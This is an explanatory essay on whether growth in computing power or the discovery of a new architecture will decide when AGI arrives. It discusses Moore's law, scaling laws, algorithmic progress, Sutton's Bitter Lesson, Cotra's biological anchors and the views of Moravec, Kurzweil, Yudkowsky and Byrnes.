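# Whether compute or architecture decides which approach to AGI arrives first

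## Moore's law, compute, algorithmic efficiency and the candidate approaches

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, though forecasters differ on the exact test. Some researchers are trying to build it by enlarging the language models that companies already sell, some are looking for a better way for machines to learn, and some want to copy the brain. All three approaches need computing power ("compute") and knowledge, but in very different proportions.

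Suppose one team working on AGI has a method that it expects to work, but only on a computer far larger than anyone can now afford. Another team expects an ordinary data centre to be enough, but it still needs an idea that nobody has had. Which team would finish first, and would the answer change if chips became ten times cheaper overnight?

If AGI mainly requires more compute, cheaper chips will bring it sooner. If it requires a missing idea, the effect of cheaper chips depends on how that idea is found. They won't help if it comes from theory alone, but they may help a great deal if it comes from trying many things and keeping what works. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that better hardware lets researchers test algorithms faster, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise links more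 compute to more experiments. Some ideas have also existed long before computers were powerful enough to use them. Neural networks, the family of methods behind today's AI, are decades old, but *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) dates the first computers able to train large ones on realistic problems to the late 2000s.

"Faster hardware" can mean more transistors on a chip, more computation per dollar, or a bigger computer for the largest projects. These grow at different rates for different reasons, so the phrase is too imprecise to settle which approach to AGI arrives first.

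### Transistors, prices and training runs

Gordon Moore was running research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), which explained how the number of components on a chip affects the cost of each one. An integrated circuit puts many components, such as transistors, on one piece of silicon. Adding components makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. But a chip with more components is also more likely to contain a faulty one, and past some point the cost of the wasted chips outweighs the saving. At any given time, then, there is a number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. Moore put that number at 50, expected it to reach about 1,000 within five years, and observed that it had roughly doubled every year. He saw no reason for the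 pace to change much for another ten years, which implied 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction, he extrapolated from five data points.

The prediction held, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the growth into its sources. By the doubling rule, complexity should have risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that gave more of the surface to working components and less to the isolation and wiring between them. He thought cleverness could add only another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. That is roughly consistent with the growth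 from larger chips and finer lines alone, since 640-fold over sixteen years is a doubling every 1.7 years.

People now call that two-year doubling Moore's law. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) stresses that it is an observation about transistor counts, not a law of nature. The industry came to treat it as a target, though, which helped make it true. Even in this standard example of steady hardware progress, ideas were the largest single factor up to 1975.

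Chip buyers care less about transistors than about price-performance, the computation per second that each dollar buys. The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) gives the peak FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most AI systems.

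More transistors usually improve a chip's price-performance, but it also depends on other factors, including what the seller charges. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, notes that Nvidia sells its chips at a relatively high margin, whereas Google and Amazon get their own designs at close to the cost of production. Two chips with the same number of transistors can therefore differ considerably in price-performance. Peak speed also overstates the performance of all these chips in practice, because real workloads rarely keep a chip fully busy.

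Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It equals the speed each chip actually achieves, multiplied by the number of chips and the running time. Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 chips, each achieving 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, for a million seconds (about twelve days). The training run uses 10²³ FLOP. Two years later, chips are twice as fast, on a loose reading of Moore's law. The company buys 10,000 of them and runs them for three million seconds, using 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute has risen sixtyfold. Faster chips account for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of thirty comes from buying ten times as many chips and running them three times as long.

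Training compute can therefore grow much faster than transistor counts or price-performance, and it has. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found that training compute kept pace with Moore's law until about 2010 and has grown much faster since. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since then to increased spending. On a fixed budget, training compute still grows as long as engineers keep improving price-performance. But a budget that multiplies every year is eventually limited by the size of the company, and then by the size of the economy. A forecast that extends the trend in training compute therefore assumes, among other things, that spending will keep growing.

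Figures like these span such a wide range that people in the field talk in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the company in the example gained a little under two. Charts usually have a logarithmic scale, on which each step up multiplies the value by the same factor and growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line.

### What compute buys, and what a better method is worth

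Researchers can predict fairly well how a language model's error falls as its training grows. Such a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and its loss is a measure of how badly it does so. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the losses of many trained models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from the version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

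L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are fitted constants. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The remaining two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. As a rule of thumb, the training compute C is about 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token.

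Returns to compute diminish steeply. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) quotes an older fit by Kaplan and colleagues in which the removable part of the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.057. At that rate, ten times the compute removes about 12% of it, and halving it takes about 190,000 times the compute. No scaling law specifies the loss at which a model would count as AGI, so the accuracy of a compute-based forecast depends on a separate guess at that threshold.

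The alternative to buying compute is needing less of it. Algorithmic progress is a fall in the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance, whether it comes from the model's architecture, the training method or the data. (Epoch AI prefers "software progress", on the ground that much of the improvement may come from better data and not from algorithms at all.)

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, for which Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give a recipe:

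1. Train a model the old way with compute C and note its score.
2. Add the improvement, keep the training compute at C, and note the new score.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old way would have needed to reach the new score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In the simplest case given by Ho and colleagues, an innovation that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss has a gain of 2. If the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP, the new one needs 5 × 10²³. A laboratory that uses the full 10²⁴ FLOP on the new method gets the result that the old method would have given with 2 × 10²⁴. Its effective compute is therefore 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is its training compute multiplied by the gain over a stated baseline. If the laboratory also uses ten times as many operations, its effective compute rises to twenty times the original 10²⁴ FLOP. Hernandez and Brown (2020) considered a similar comparison in *Measuring the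 Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, asking how much the models of 2012 would have had to be scaled up to match those of 2018.

Effective compute measures improvements in ideas and hardware on a single scale, which is convenient for forecasting but can hide how gains vary between tasks and how they combine. Davidson and colleagues warn that an improvement equivalent to five times the compute on one benchmark may be less useful overall than five times the compute, because extra training tends to help with most tasks, while learning to use a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) combined several improvements in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that the total gain was well below the product of the separate gains.

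A gain can depend on scale, which is the complication most relevant to the two teams. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute rather than a single number. In an invented example, the removable loss of an old method falls as compute to the power −0.05 and that of a new method as compute to the power −0.06, and the two perform equally well at 10¹⁶ FLOP. At that size the new method has a gain of 1, meaning no improvement. When the old method uses 10²² FLOP, the new one matches it with 10²¹, a gain of 10. A team limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP would try the new method, see no benefit and reasonably drop it.

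Some improvements combine a new idea with more computing power, and neither helps much without the other, so it makes little sense to credit just one of them. It is disputed how much of past progress came from such improvements.

### The candidate approaches

The leading real candidate for such an improvement is the move from the LSTM to the Transformer. Both are architectures, or designs for the structure of a neural network. The learning rule is separate from the architecture, and developers train both kinds of network by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps that lower the loss.

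The LSTM (long short-term memory network) dates from the 1990s. It reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size from each step to the next, so anything the network will need later has to fit into that memory. Learned "gates" set how much of the memory to keep and how much to overwrite. Because step 500 depends on the result of step 499, extra chips cannot work on both at once.

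The Transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, has no such running memory. An operation called attention compares each token with the others available to it and draws in information from the most relevant ones, using weights that the model learns. During training the whole text is available in advance, so the computer can process all positions together, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* credits the Transformer with making parallel training much more effective. Without that property, a company with ten times the chips would struggle to use them on a single model.

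Of the candidate approaches, scaling up Transformers requires the least new invention. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The approach mainly needs chips, data, electricity and money, so it is one of those that depend more on compute than on a new architecture. It is uncertain whether it would lead to AGI at any scale.

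A new learning architecture might improve on the Transformer as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, or it might depart further by also replacing the learning rule, as in a system that learns from as few examples as a child does. Its compute requirement is unknown because nobody has developed it yet. Eth groups efforts of both kinds as "de novo" AGI, in which programmers devise the algorithms from the ground up, and judges that sufficiently advanced hardware and AI research would be enough to achieve it.

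Neuromorphic or brain-inspired AI uses key features of the brain's architecture without copying any one brain. Its bottleneck is conceptual neuroscience, because researchers have to work out which features produce intelligence and which are accidents of biology.

In whole brain emulation, developers would scan a particular person's brain, translate the scan into a model and run the model on a computer. If the copy were faithful enough, they could in principle succeed without knowing why the brain works. Eth expects emulation to need more hardware than brain-inspired AI, because it has to simulate many details of brain function. He also thinks it unlikely without nanoscale probes that can record activity below the level of the single cell in a living brain. Faster chips would help to design such probes, but people would still have to build them and put them in a brain, so emulation could stall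 even if the necessary computer and theory were available.

Large-scale evolutionary search replaces insight with compute almost entirely. A program generates many candidate systems, tests them, keeps the best, varies those and repeats. The main reason to take the approach seriously is that biological evolution produced human intelligence with no designer, though the enormous number of trials is a strong ground for doubt. A smaller search could also help a team looking for the missing idea. Eth lists genetic algorithms, a method of this type, among the ways better hardware leads to better software.

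There are three competing views on what decides which approach to AGI arrives first. The first is that compute sets the date, because workable methods already exist or will be found soon after the hardware can run them. On this view, the team with the most compute wins, at a date that depends on how fast compute grows. The second is that architecture sets the date, because present methods would fall short at any affordable size. Everyone would then be waiting for a new idea, and hardware trends are a poor guide to when it will come. The third is that new ideas are necessary but compute decides which ones researchers find, because the ideas that survive are those that can be tested and perform well on the hardware of the day.

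## The case that compute sets the date

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded that AI had fallen short of early expectations because its computers were too slow, rather than because the field lacked some essential idea. In the 1950s AI researchers had some of the largest computers in the world and expected them to reason before long, but in 1980 a robot at Stanford still needed five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles.

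### Thirty years at one speed

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimates that computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an individual AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). As funding shrank and the number of research groups grew, the field used the gains to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Groups moved from machines costing a few million dollars in the 1960s to $100,000 computers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer delivered 1 MIPS, and nobody needed anything cheaper. From then on the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

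Programs could soon read print and transcribe continuous speech, and robot vehicles drove across the country. In 1996, a theorem prover running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS machine proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

Moravec compares chess with the rest of AI. Computer companies wanted publicity, so they lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the lean decades, and chess programs kept improving while most of AI stood still. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Moravec credits the progress to "a handful of good ideas" and, above all, to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

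This is close to a natural experiment, though not a clean one. Chess also attracted talented programmers and chip designers, as Moravec acknowledges, and it suits fast computers unusually well. Its rules define every legal move, so a program can search ahead without understanding much. A robot in a cluttered room has no such list of moves, and a faster machine might have helped it much less. Still, Moravec had already named weak processing power as the main obstacle in *Intelligent Machines* (1977), halfway through the stagnation, so he did not invent the explanation afterward.

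The harder problem is that the methods changed along with the machines. Moravec writes that hand-crafted programs gave the best results at 1 MIPS, but at 100 MIPS programs had so many parameters that learning adjusted them better than a programmer could. Character readers also moved from hand-built detectors for parts of letters to systems that learned everything from examples. Faster hardware may have caused that change, but the record doesn't show how much the hardware or the new methods would have achieved alone. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, nevertheless describes a route to robot intelligence that "demands no great theories or insights", because evolution also produced intelligence in small steps.

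Moravec's forecasts are mixed evidence for this case. According to *Moore's Law*, an account of his 1988 prediction, hardware reached the level he projected for 2010 two years early, but human-level AI did not arrive in 2010. (On another reading, he meant about 2028, when the same power would fit in a personal computer.) One explanation is that training a system takes far more compute than running it. By 1998 Moravec had partly allowed for this, imagining factories that would train robot software on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the result into every robot. He also expected cheap machines to match the brain's processing power in the 2020s.

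### Beyond the transistor

Moravec's dates require computation to keep getting cheaper, and transistors cannot shrink forever. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that this limit hardly matters. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology in the series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each improved slowly, then fast, then levelled off, and the next one took over. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

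He also gave a simple model of why the growth is exponential. Let V be the computing power a dollar buys and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W. He also assumes that W grows at a rate proportional to V, since engineers design each generation of computers with the last. Together these give

dW/dt = kW

with k a constant, and the solution is exponential growth. If spending on computers also rises exponentially and adds to the rate of learning, the growth rate itself goes up over time.

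The weak point is that k is constant, which means a given amount of knowledge and computing always yields the same proportional improvement, however many of the easy improvements engineers have already made. Moore's 1975 analysis contradicts this, since he expected the gains from clever circuit design to be nearly used up.

Even so, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is faster than Kurzweil's yearly doubling, but Epoch's figure includes the number of chips sold as well as the power of each chip, so it partly reflects customers' willingness to spend.

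Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software of intelligence to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its design. He was confident of the date because he believed that scanners would also improve exponentially. His argument therefore depends on a second trend, in instruments and neuroscience, and a correct forecast of chip prices is not evidence that this trend will hold.

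### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the case from the history of AI methods. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods which make use of computation have beaten the alternatives "by a large margin". He describes a pattern with four steps:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
2. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying.
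3. Progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way.
4. A breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which applies more computation through search or learning.

On this account, researchers keep repeating the mistake because research projects end before compute becomes much cheaper. Suppose a speech recogniser with hand-written rules gets 70% of words right and gains nothing from extra compute, while a learning program gets 50% right and gains ten percentage points with every tenfold increase. If a fixed budget buys ten times the compute every five years, the rules are still well ahead at the end of a three-year project, so choosing them is sensible for that project. The two programs are level after ten years, and the learning program leads by ten points after fifteen.

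Sutton gives four examples. In chess, the programs that beat Kasparov relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Some twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning to judge positions by playing themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computation. Deep learning later relied still more on computation. In computer vision, neural networks that learn their own features have replaced methods that used edges and other features designed by hand.

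The cases are real, but the winning systems used more human knowledge than a quick reading suggests. According to Moravec, Deep Blue had a large database of openings and endgames, rules for scoring positions that its makers tuned with the help of grandmasters, and 256 chips designed for chess. Its advantage over other chess programs was mostly speed, so Sutton is right about what made the difference, but its method was hardly general.

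Some later evidence from outside his four cases supports his view. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a review of twenty years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found strong adherence to the lesson's principles. It also cites a study of reinforcement learning in which general techniques for stabilising training beat techniques specific to the field.

### Where the human ingenuity went

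The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that the human contribution had moved elsewhere. His main example is the convolutional network, the kind of neural network behind the breakthrough in image labelling. It applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, so it does not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. People designed this feature, and Brooks expects that a network that had to learn it would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture for each problem, plan the training, and assemble and label the data. *What I Read* (2021) quotes an article that lists the computer scientist Shimon Whiteson as another critic who sees substantial human ingenuity in all of Sutton's examples.

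Sutton had already conceded that convolution is one of the few notions that modern vision systems still build in. He and Brooks disagree about how much that matters.

Some of this hidden work is also counted as growth in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping chips busy takes a lot of engineering as they get faster and training runs spread over more of them. If a company uses the same share of its chips' peak speed as last year, but on a much larger system, an outsider records growth in compute and no progress in methods, even though that share would have fallen without a year of new methods.

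Brooks was less accurate about cost. He warned that progress in single chips was slowing drastically, and that ever larger training runs were unsustainable because only very big companies could pay for them. Those companies did pay for them. If anything, his complaint supports the compute view that the team with the most compute will reach AGI first.

The part of the lesson that survives is narrower than "compute wins", and it is partly a claim about architecture. Sutton names only two kinds of method, search and learning, that seem to improve without limit as compute grows. Most programs finish sooner on a faster computer but give no better results. Learning systems also differ in how much compute they can use, and the Transformer can use far more chips than the LSTM. Someone had to invent it before spending today's budgets on language models could achieve much. A defender of the compute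 view can reply that someone was bound to invent it once there were enough chips to make it worthwhile. That may be true, but Sutton's four cases can't establish it, because he chose fields in which someone did find a suitable method.

### From scaling laws to a date

The scaling hypothesis applies the lesson to a method that already exists. It holds that a known architecture, usually the Transformer, will acquire general abilities if developers keep increasing its size, data and training compute. Scaling laws are the main evidence. Loss falls so smoothly as these increase that developers can fit a curve to small models and predict the loss of a large one before training it. Few other research programmes allow this kind of prediction, which is why people who hold the view feel able to talk about dates. If an approach depends on an idea that no one has had yet, there is no such curve to extrapolate.

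But the curve predicts loss, and dating AGI requires predicting ability. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, tries to connect the two. It uses data from METR, which measures the length of a task by how long people take to do it, then estimates the length of task an AI model can complete half the time. Ten times the training compute goes with tasks about five times as long. At that rate, going from one-hour tasks to 25-hour tasks would take a hundred times the compute. However, newer models also have better algorithms, so comparing models from different years attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute. A comment on the post adds that reinforcement learning became a major part of training during 2025, and that earlier trends may be a poor guide to what follows.

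Sutton doubts that language models are an example of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation but objected that they also take in a great deal of human knowledge through the text they imitate. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually. In his 2019 essay he had already called for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". If he is right, compute will still matter most in the end, but people who extrapolate from language models are extrapolating from the wrong method. Developers have since moved some way towards what he wants by using reinforcement learning, which lets a model learn from its own scored attempts, though the model still starts from human text.

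### One scale for brains and machines

Jacob Cannell makes a bolder claim, that a single quantity explains most of the difference in ability between successful learning systems, biological and artificial alike. The quantity is

P = C × T

where C is the rate at which a system computes and T is how long it learns. For a neural network P is the training compute. For an animal it is the computation its brain performs over the period in which it learns.

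Cannell compared eight brains or brain regions with nine artificial networks. His estimates run from 10¹¹ operations for a roundworm to 10²⁵ for a human, with 10¹⁷ for a honey bee and 3 × 10²³ for the language model GPT-3 in between. The ordering looks broadly sensible. He takes this as evidence that the human brain has no secret architecture and is a standard primate brain that is larger, trains for longer and can learn from what earlier people wrote down. He thinks new algorithms may still be necessary, but that a lack of them rarely holds back progress, because testing an idea takes far more resources than coming up with one. He put the chance of AGI by 2032 at about 75%.

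The fit is less impressive than it looks, because on a scale covering fourteen orders of magnitude, a model can be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still put most things in the right order. The abilities are also hard to rank. Cannell places a program that plays Minecraft near cats and ravens. Readers objected to that placement and to his first description of how well the program played, which he corrected. AlphaGo has a higher P than the honey bee or the lizard, but it can only play Go.

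Cannell's table also shows that compute alone is not enough. The computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum performed about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, thousands of times his figure for a human life, and learned nothing. His rule applies only to "sufficiently flexible and efficient" architectures and learning algorithms, and it depends heavily on that condition. He accepts this, predicting that developers will train many models with more compute than a human brain uses and that most people will agree they are not AGI.

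The link between compute and ability also changes over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates, with very wide uncertainty, that the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. If that is even roughly right, the same P produces noticeably more ability each year. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that some innovations help only at large scale. Defenders of the compute view can therefore argue that fast progress in software may itself depend on growing compute.

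### A deadline set by the slowest route

The most careful version of the case does not assume that the compute-heavy approach wins. Ajeya Cotra developed it in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, and her colleague Holden Karnofsky defended it. The report takes one very wasteful approach, training a huge model by trial and error on the hardest things people do, and estimates when somebody could afford it. By then, the argument runs, either someone will have built transformative AI that way or someone will have found a cheaper way. (Transformative AI here means AI that automates enough of science and technology to change the world, which is close to AGI but not identical.)

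The reasoning is that the arrival date is the earliest date at which any approach succeeds, so it can't be later than the date at which this one does. As a probability,

P(arrival by year Y) ≥ p × q

Here p is the chance that the wasteful approach works at all, and q is the chance that, if it does, developers can afford it by year Y and have solved the remaining problems, such as finding training data. With invented values of 0.6 for p and 0.7 for q, the chance of AGI arriving by that year is at least 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, because better ideas can only raise it.

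In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI the way the report describes, and he agrees that compute probably isn't the only obstacle. But on the report's projections, developers will be "swimming in compute" by 2060, with enough for models ten times the size of a human brain. They will also have had forty years to work on everything else. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50%.

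The inequality is valid, but the bound's usefulness depends on p. Someone who thinks today's methods would level off well short of AGI at any size will set p near zero, which makes the bound worthless. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as rejecting the method altogether, though he expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

A lower bound on the probability also does not limit how early AGI might come. Karnofsky nevertheless had little sympathy for anyone who gave transformative AI by 2036 more than a 50% chance. One reason was that if AI has to train on tasks that take a great deal of computation to attempt even once, there will be too little compute by 2036 under the projections in Cotra's report. He also doubted that fifteen years would be enough to assemble the right data and training environments, and saw no particular reason to expect a new paradigm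 in that time. A shortage of compute for the wasteful approach does not rule out an approach that needs less, so the affordability argument needs those other judgements to set an upper limit on the probability. That upper limit has held up less well than the rest of the argument. Cotra's report gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her disputed assumptions held up but that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". An early arrival would be compatible with her reasoning, but it would mean that the date on which the wasteful approach became affordable had been a poor guide to when to expect AGI.

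### What would count against the view

The clearest counterexample would be a small team that built AGI with a method that could have run on the hardware of ten or fifteen years earlier. The field would have had enough compute all along but lacked the idea. A method that needs little compute to run, but that could be found only through thousands of compute-intensive experiments, would be much weaker evidence, because compute would still have set the date of the discovery.

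The view would also be less plausible if several tenfold increases in training compute lowered the loss as predicted but left models no better at unfamiliar work. One disappointing model would not be enough, since a training run can go wrong for many reasons. If developers could afford even the largest training runs in Cotra's report for a decade or two, tried them, and still had no AGI, it would be hard to keep claiming that compute was the main thing missing.

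Someone could test Moravec's history in a similar way, by shrinking today's best algorithms to fit a 1-MIPS computer and giving them the tasks that defeated researchers in the 1970s. If the algorithms did little better than the programs of the time, he was right that slow computers caused the stagnation, but if they did far better, researchers spent much of those thirty years without the ideas they needed.

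## The case that the right architecture sets the date

Nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs, so knowing how fast computers improve isn't enough to predict when it will arrive. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, makes this objection in an imaginary conversation with the Moravec of 1988, who has just predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky's Moravec argues that even if two of his figures are wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the date moves by only about seven years.

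Yudkowsky replies that the timing of AGI is a product of three factors, and that Moravec's graph covers only one of them:

1. "The availability of computing power over time", which people can measure and which looks steady on a graph.
2. The pace at which people learn more about cognitive science and algorithms. Nobody has a good way to put a number on this.
3. A function that gives "the amount of computing power required to create AGI" at any particular level of knowledge about cognition. About this, he writes, we know almost nothing.

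Ignorance of any one of them is enough to ruin the forecast. ("Product" is meant loosely, since these are not three numbers to multiply.) Let C(t) be the compute a project can afford at time t, K(t) what people know by then, and R(K) the compute that AGI requires given that knowledge. AGI becomes possible once

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest project can use 10²⁶ FLOP and that this grows tenfold every two years. Gradual improvements in method also cut the requirement tenfold every two years, so the gap between available and required compute shrinks tenfold each year. If present methods need 10³⁴ FLOP, AGI is eight years away. If they need 10⁴⁰, it is fourteen years away, even though compute grows at the same rate. Now suppose that in the third year someone discovers a method that needs only 10²⁴ FLOP. AGI becomes possible immediately, on computers that people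 have owned for years. Faster growth in hardware would have brought it forward only if the extra hardware had helped someone make the discovery.

Yudkowsky's half-joking "Moore's Law of Mad Science" states that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were certain, nobody could use it to date the disaster, because nobody knows what the minimum is today. Similarly, cheaper computing lowers the skill needed to build AGI, since a team that understands less can make up for it by computing more. This is a reason to expect AGI eventually, as Yudkowsky does, but it doesn't give a date, because nobody knows how much skill AGI requires now.

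The objection defeats Moravec's kind of forecast, which assumes that AGI will become possible when computers match the brain. It weakens Karnofsky's argument about the slowest route less, because that argument needs only an upper limit on the compute required by one wasteful method, not the compute required by every method.

Yudkowsky does claim to know something about the third factor. He is confident that someone who really understood cognition could build a mind at least as powerful as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain puts to good use. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a moment of perception can take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps in sequence every second. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one by taking the parallel steps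 in turn, but a parallel machine with slow parts can't in general imitate a fast serial one, so some work that takes neurons a huge number of operations should take chips far fewer. He adds that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, but that figure concerns energy and is only indirect evidence that the brain's algorithm wastes operations.

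A low compute requirement doesn't mean AGI will arrive early. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, quotes Yudkowsky as saying he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually fitted AGI onto a home computer from 1995. Yudkowsky didn't know whether getting close to that would take more like a hundred years or a thousand.

### An algorithm that nobody has found

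In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that language models will never become AGI, which will instead come from a different kind of learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain. His test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. Groups of people do this unaided, so some algorithm must be capable of it. In June 2025 he judged existing systems nowhere near this. The post does not defend its premise that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm, but Byrnes expects events to settle the question quite soon.

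Byrnes starts from the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells in a characteristic arrangement. He thinks the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, which begins with random connections and learns to see, speak or reason depending on its input. For readers who doubt this, he has a fallback argument about the whole brain. Its design has to fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that same design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which has any obvious connection with survival on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks language models lack it and that their developers compensate with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

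The genome does limit the design, but that doesn't settle how much of the brain's wiring is innate. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, the genome has room for only a small fraction of the information in the brain's trillions of connections, so it can't list them one by one. Learning could supply most of the rest, as Byrnes believes, or the genome could contain compact rules that produce useful wiring before any learning starts. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at the laboratory, puts much more weight on the innate part. In lecture slides, he contrasts AI, which relies mainly on learning, with animals, which rely on innate structure, and claims that "animal learning is no better than machine learning". If he is right, a team that copied the cortex's learning rule would still lack much of what makes brains work, and would have to find a substitute for wiring that evolution took a very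 long time to produce. But innate wiring explains rocketry less well than it explains how a spider spins its first web, because rocketry is too recent for any genome to have evolved for it.

A small genome also doesn't imply a small computer, since a short program can take a huge amount of computation to run. Byrnes therefore bases his compute estimate on the brain's activity. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals cross the brain's synapses each second and that each needs about one operation, so 10¹⁴ FLOP/s should be more than enough. He suggests that the true figure may be lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a programmer who understands an algorithm can write it directly for a chip without simulating the cells that run it in the brain.

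Video game emulators show how large that difference can be. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, generally ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to reproduce it perfectly on a PC struggled to get full speed at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster, whereas less faithful imitations had run well enough on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. Byrnes expects AGI to resemble the rough imitations, whereas whole brain emulation resembles the perfect copy. But nobody knows how much detail intelligence can do without, and he admits that he offers no justification for the factor of 100. He still gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AGI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, once people had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

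By 2025 Byrnes's guess covered training as well. *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that training from scratch would take something like one consumer gaming GPU, and a thousandth or less of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. His example from that year is GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP or less. In practice he expects researchers to use around ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. He cites as a precedent that LSTMs and Transformers follow different scaling curves, so the curves for today's models need not apply to whatever replaces them. That is true, but the precedent gives no reason to expect a thousandfold difference.

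If Byrnes is right about compute, hardware stopped being the constraint some time ago. The date then depends on researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find, and one of them could succeed on a modest budget. Byrnes says "probably 5 to 25 years" and stresses that nobody knows. Once the new method does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, he thinks 0 to 30 person-years of further research would take it well past human ability, within two years at most. The company with the largest data centres would have little advantage and might not know it had competitors.

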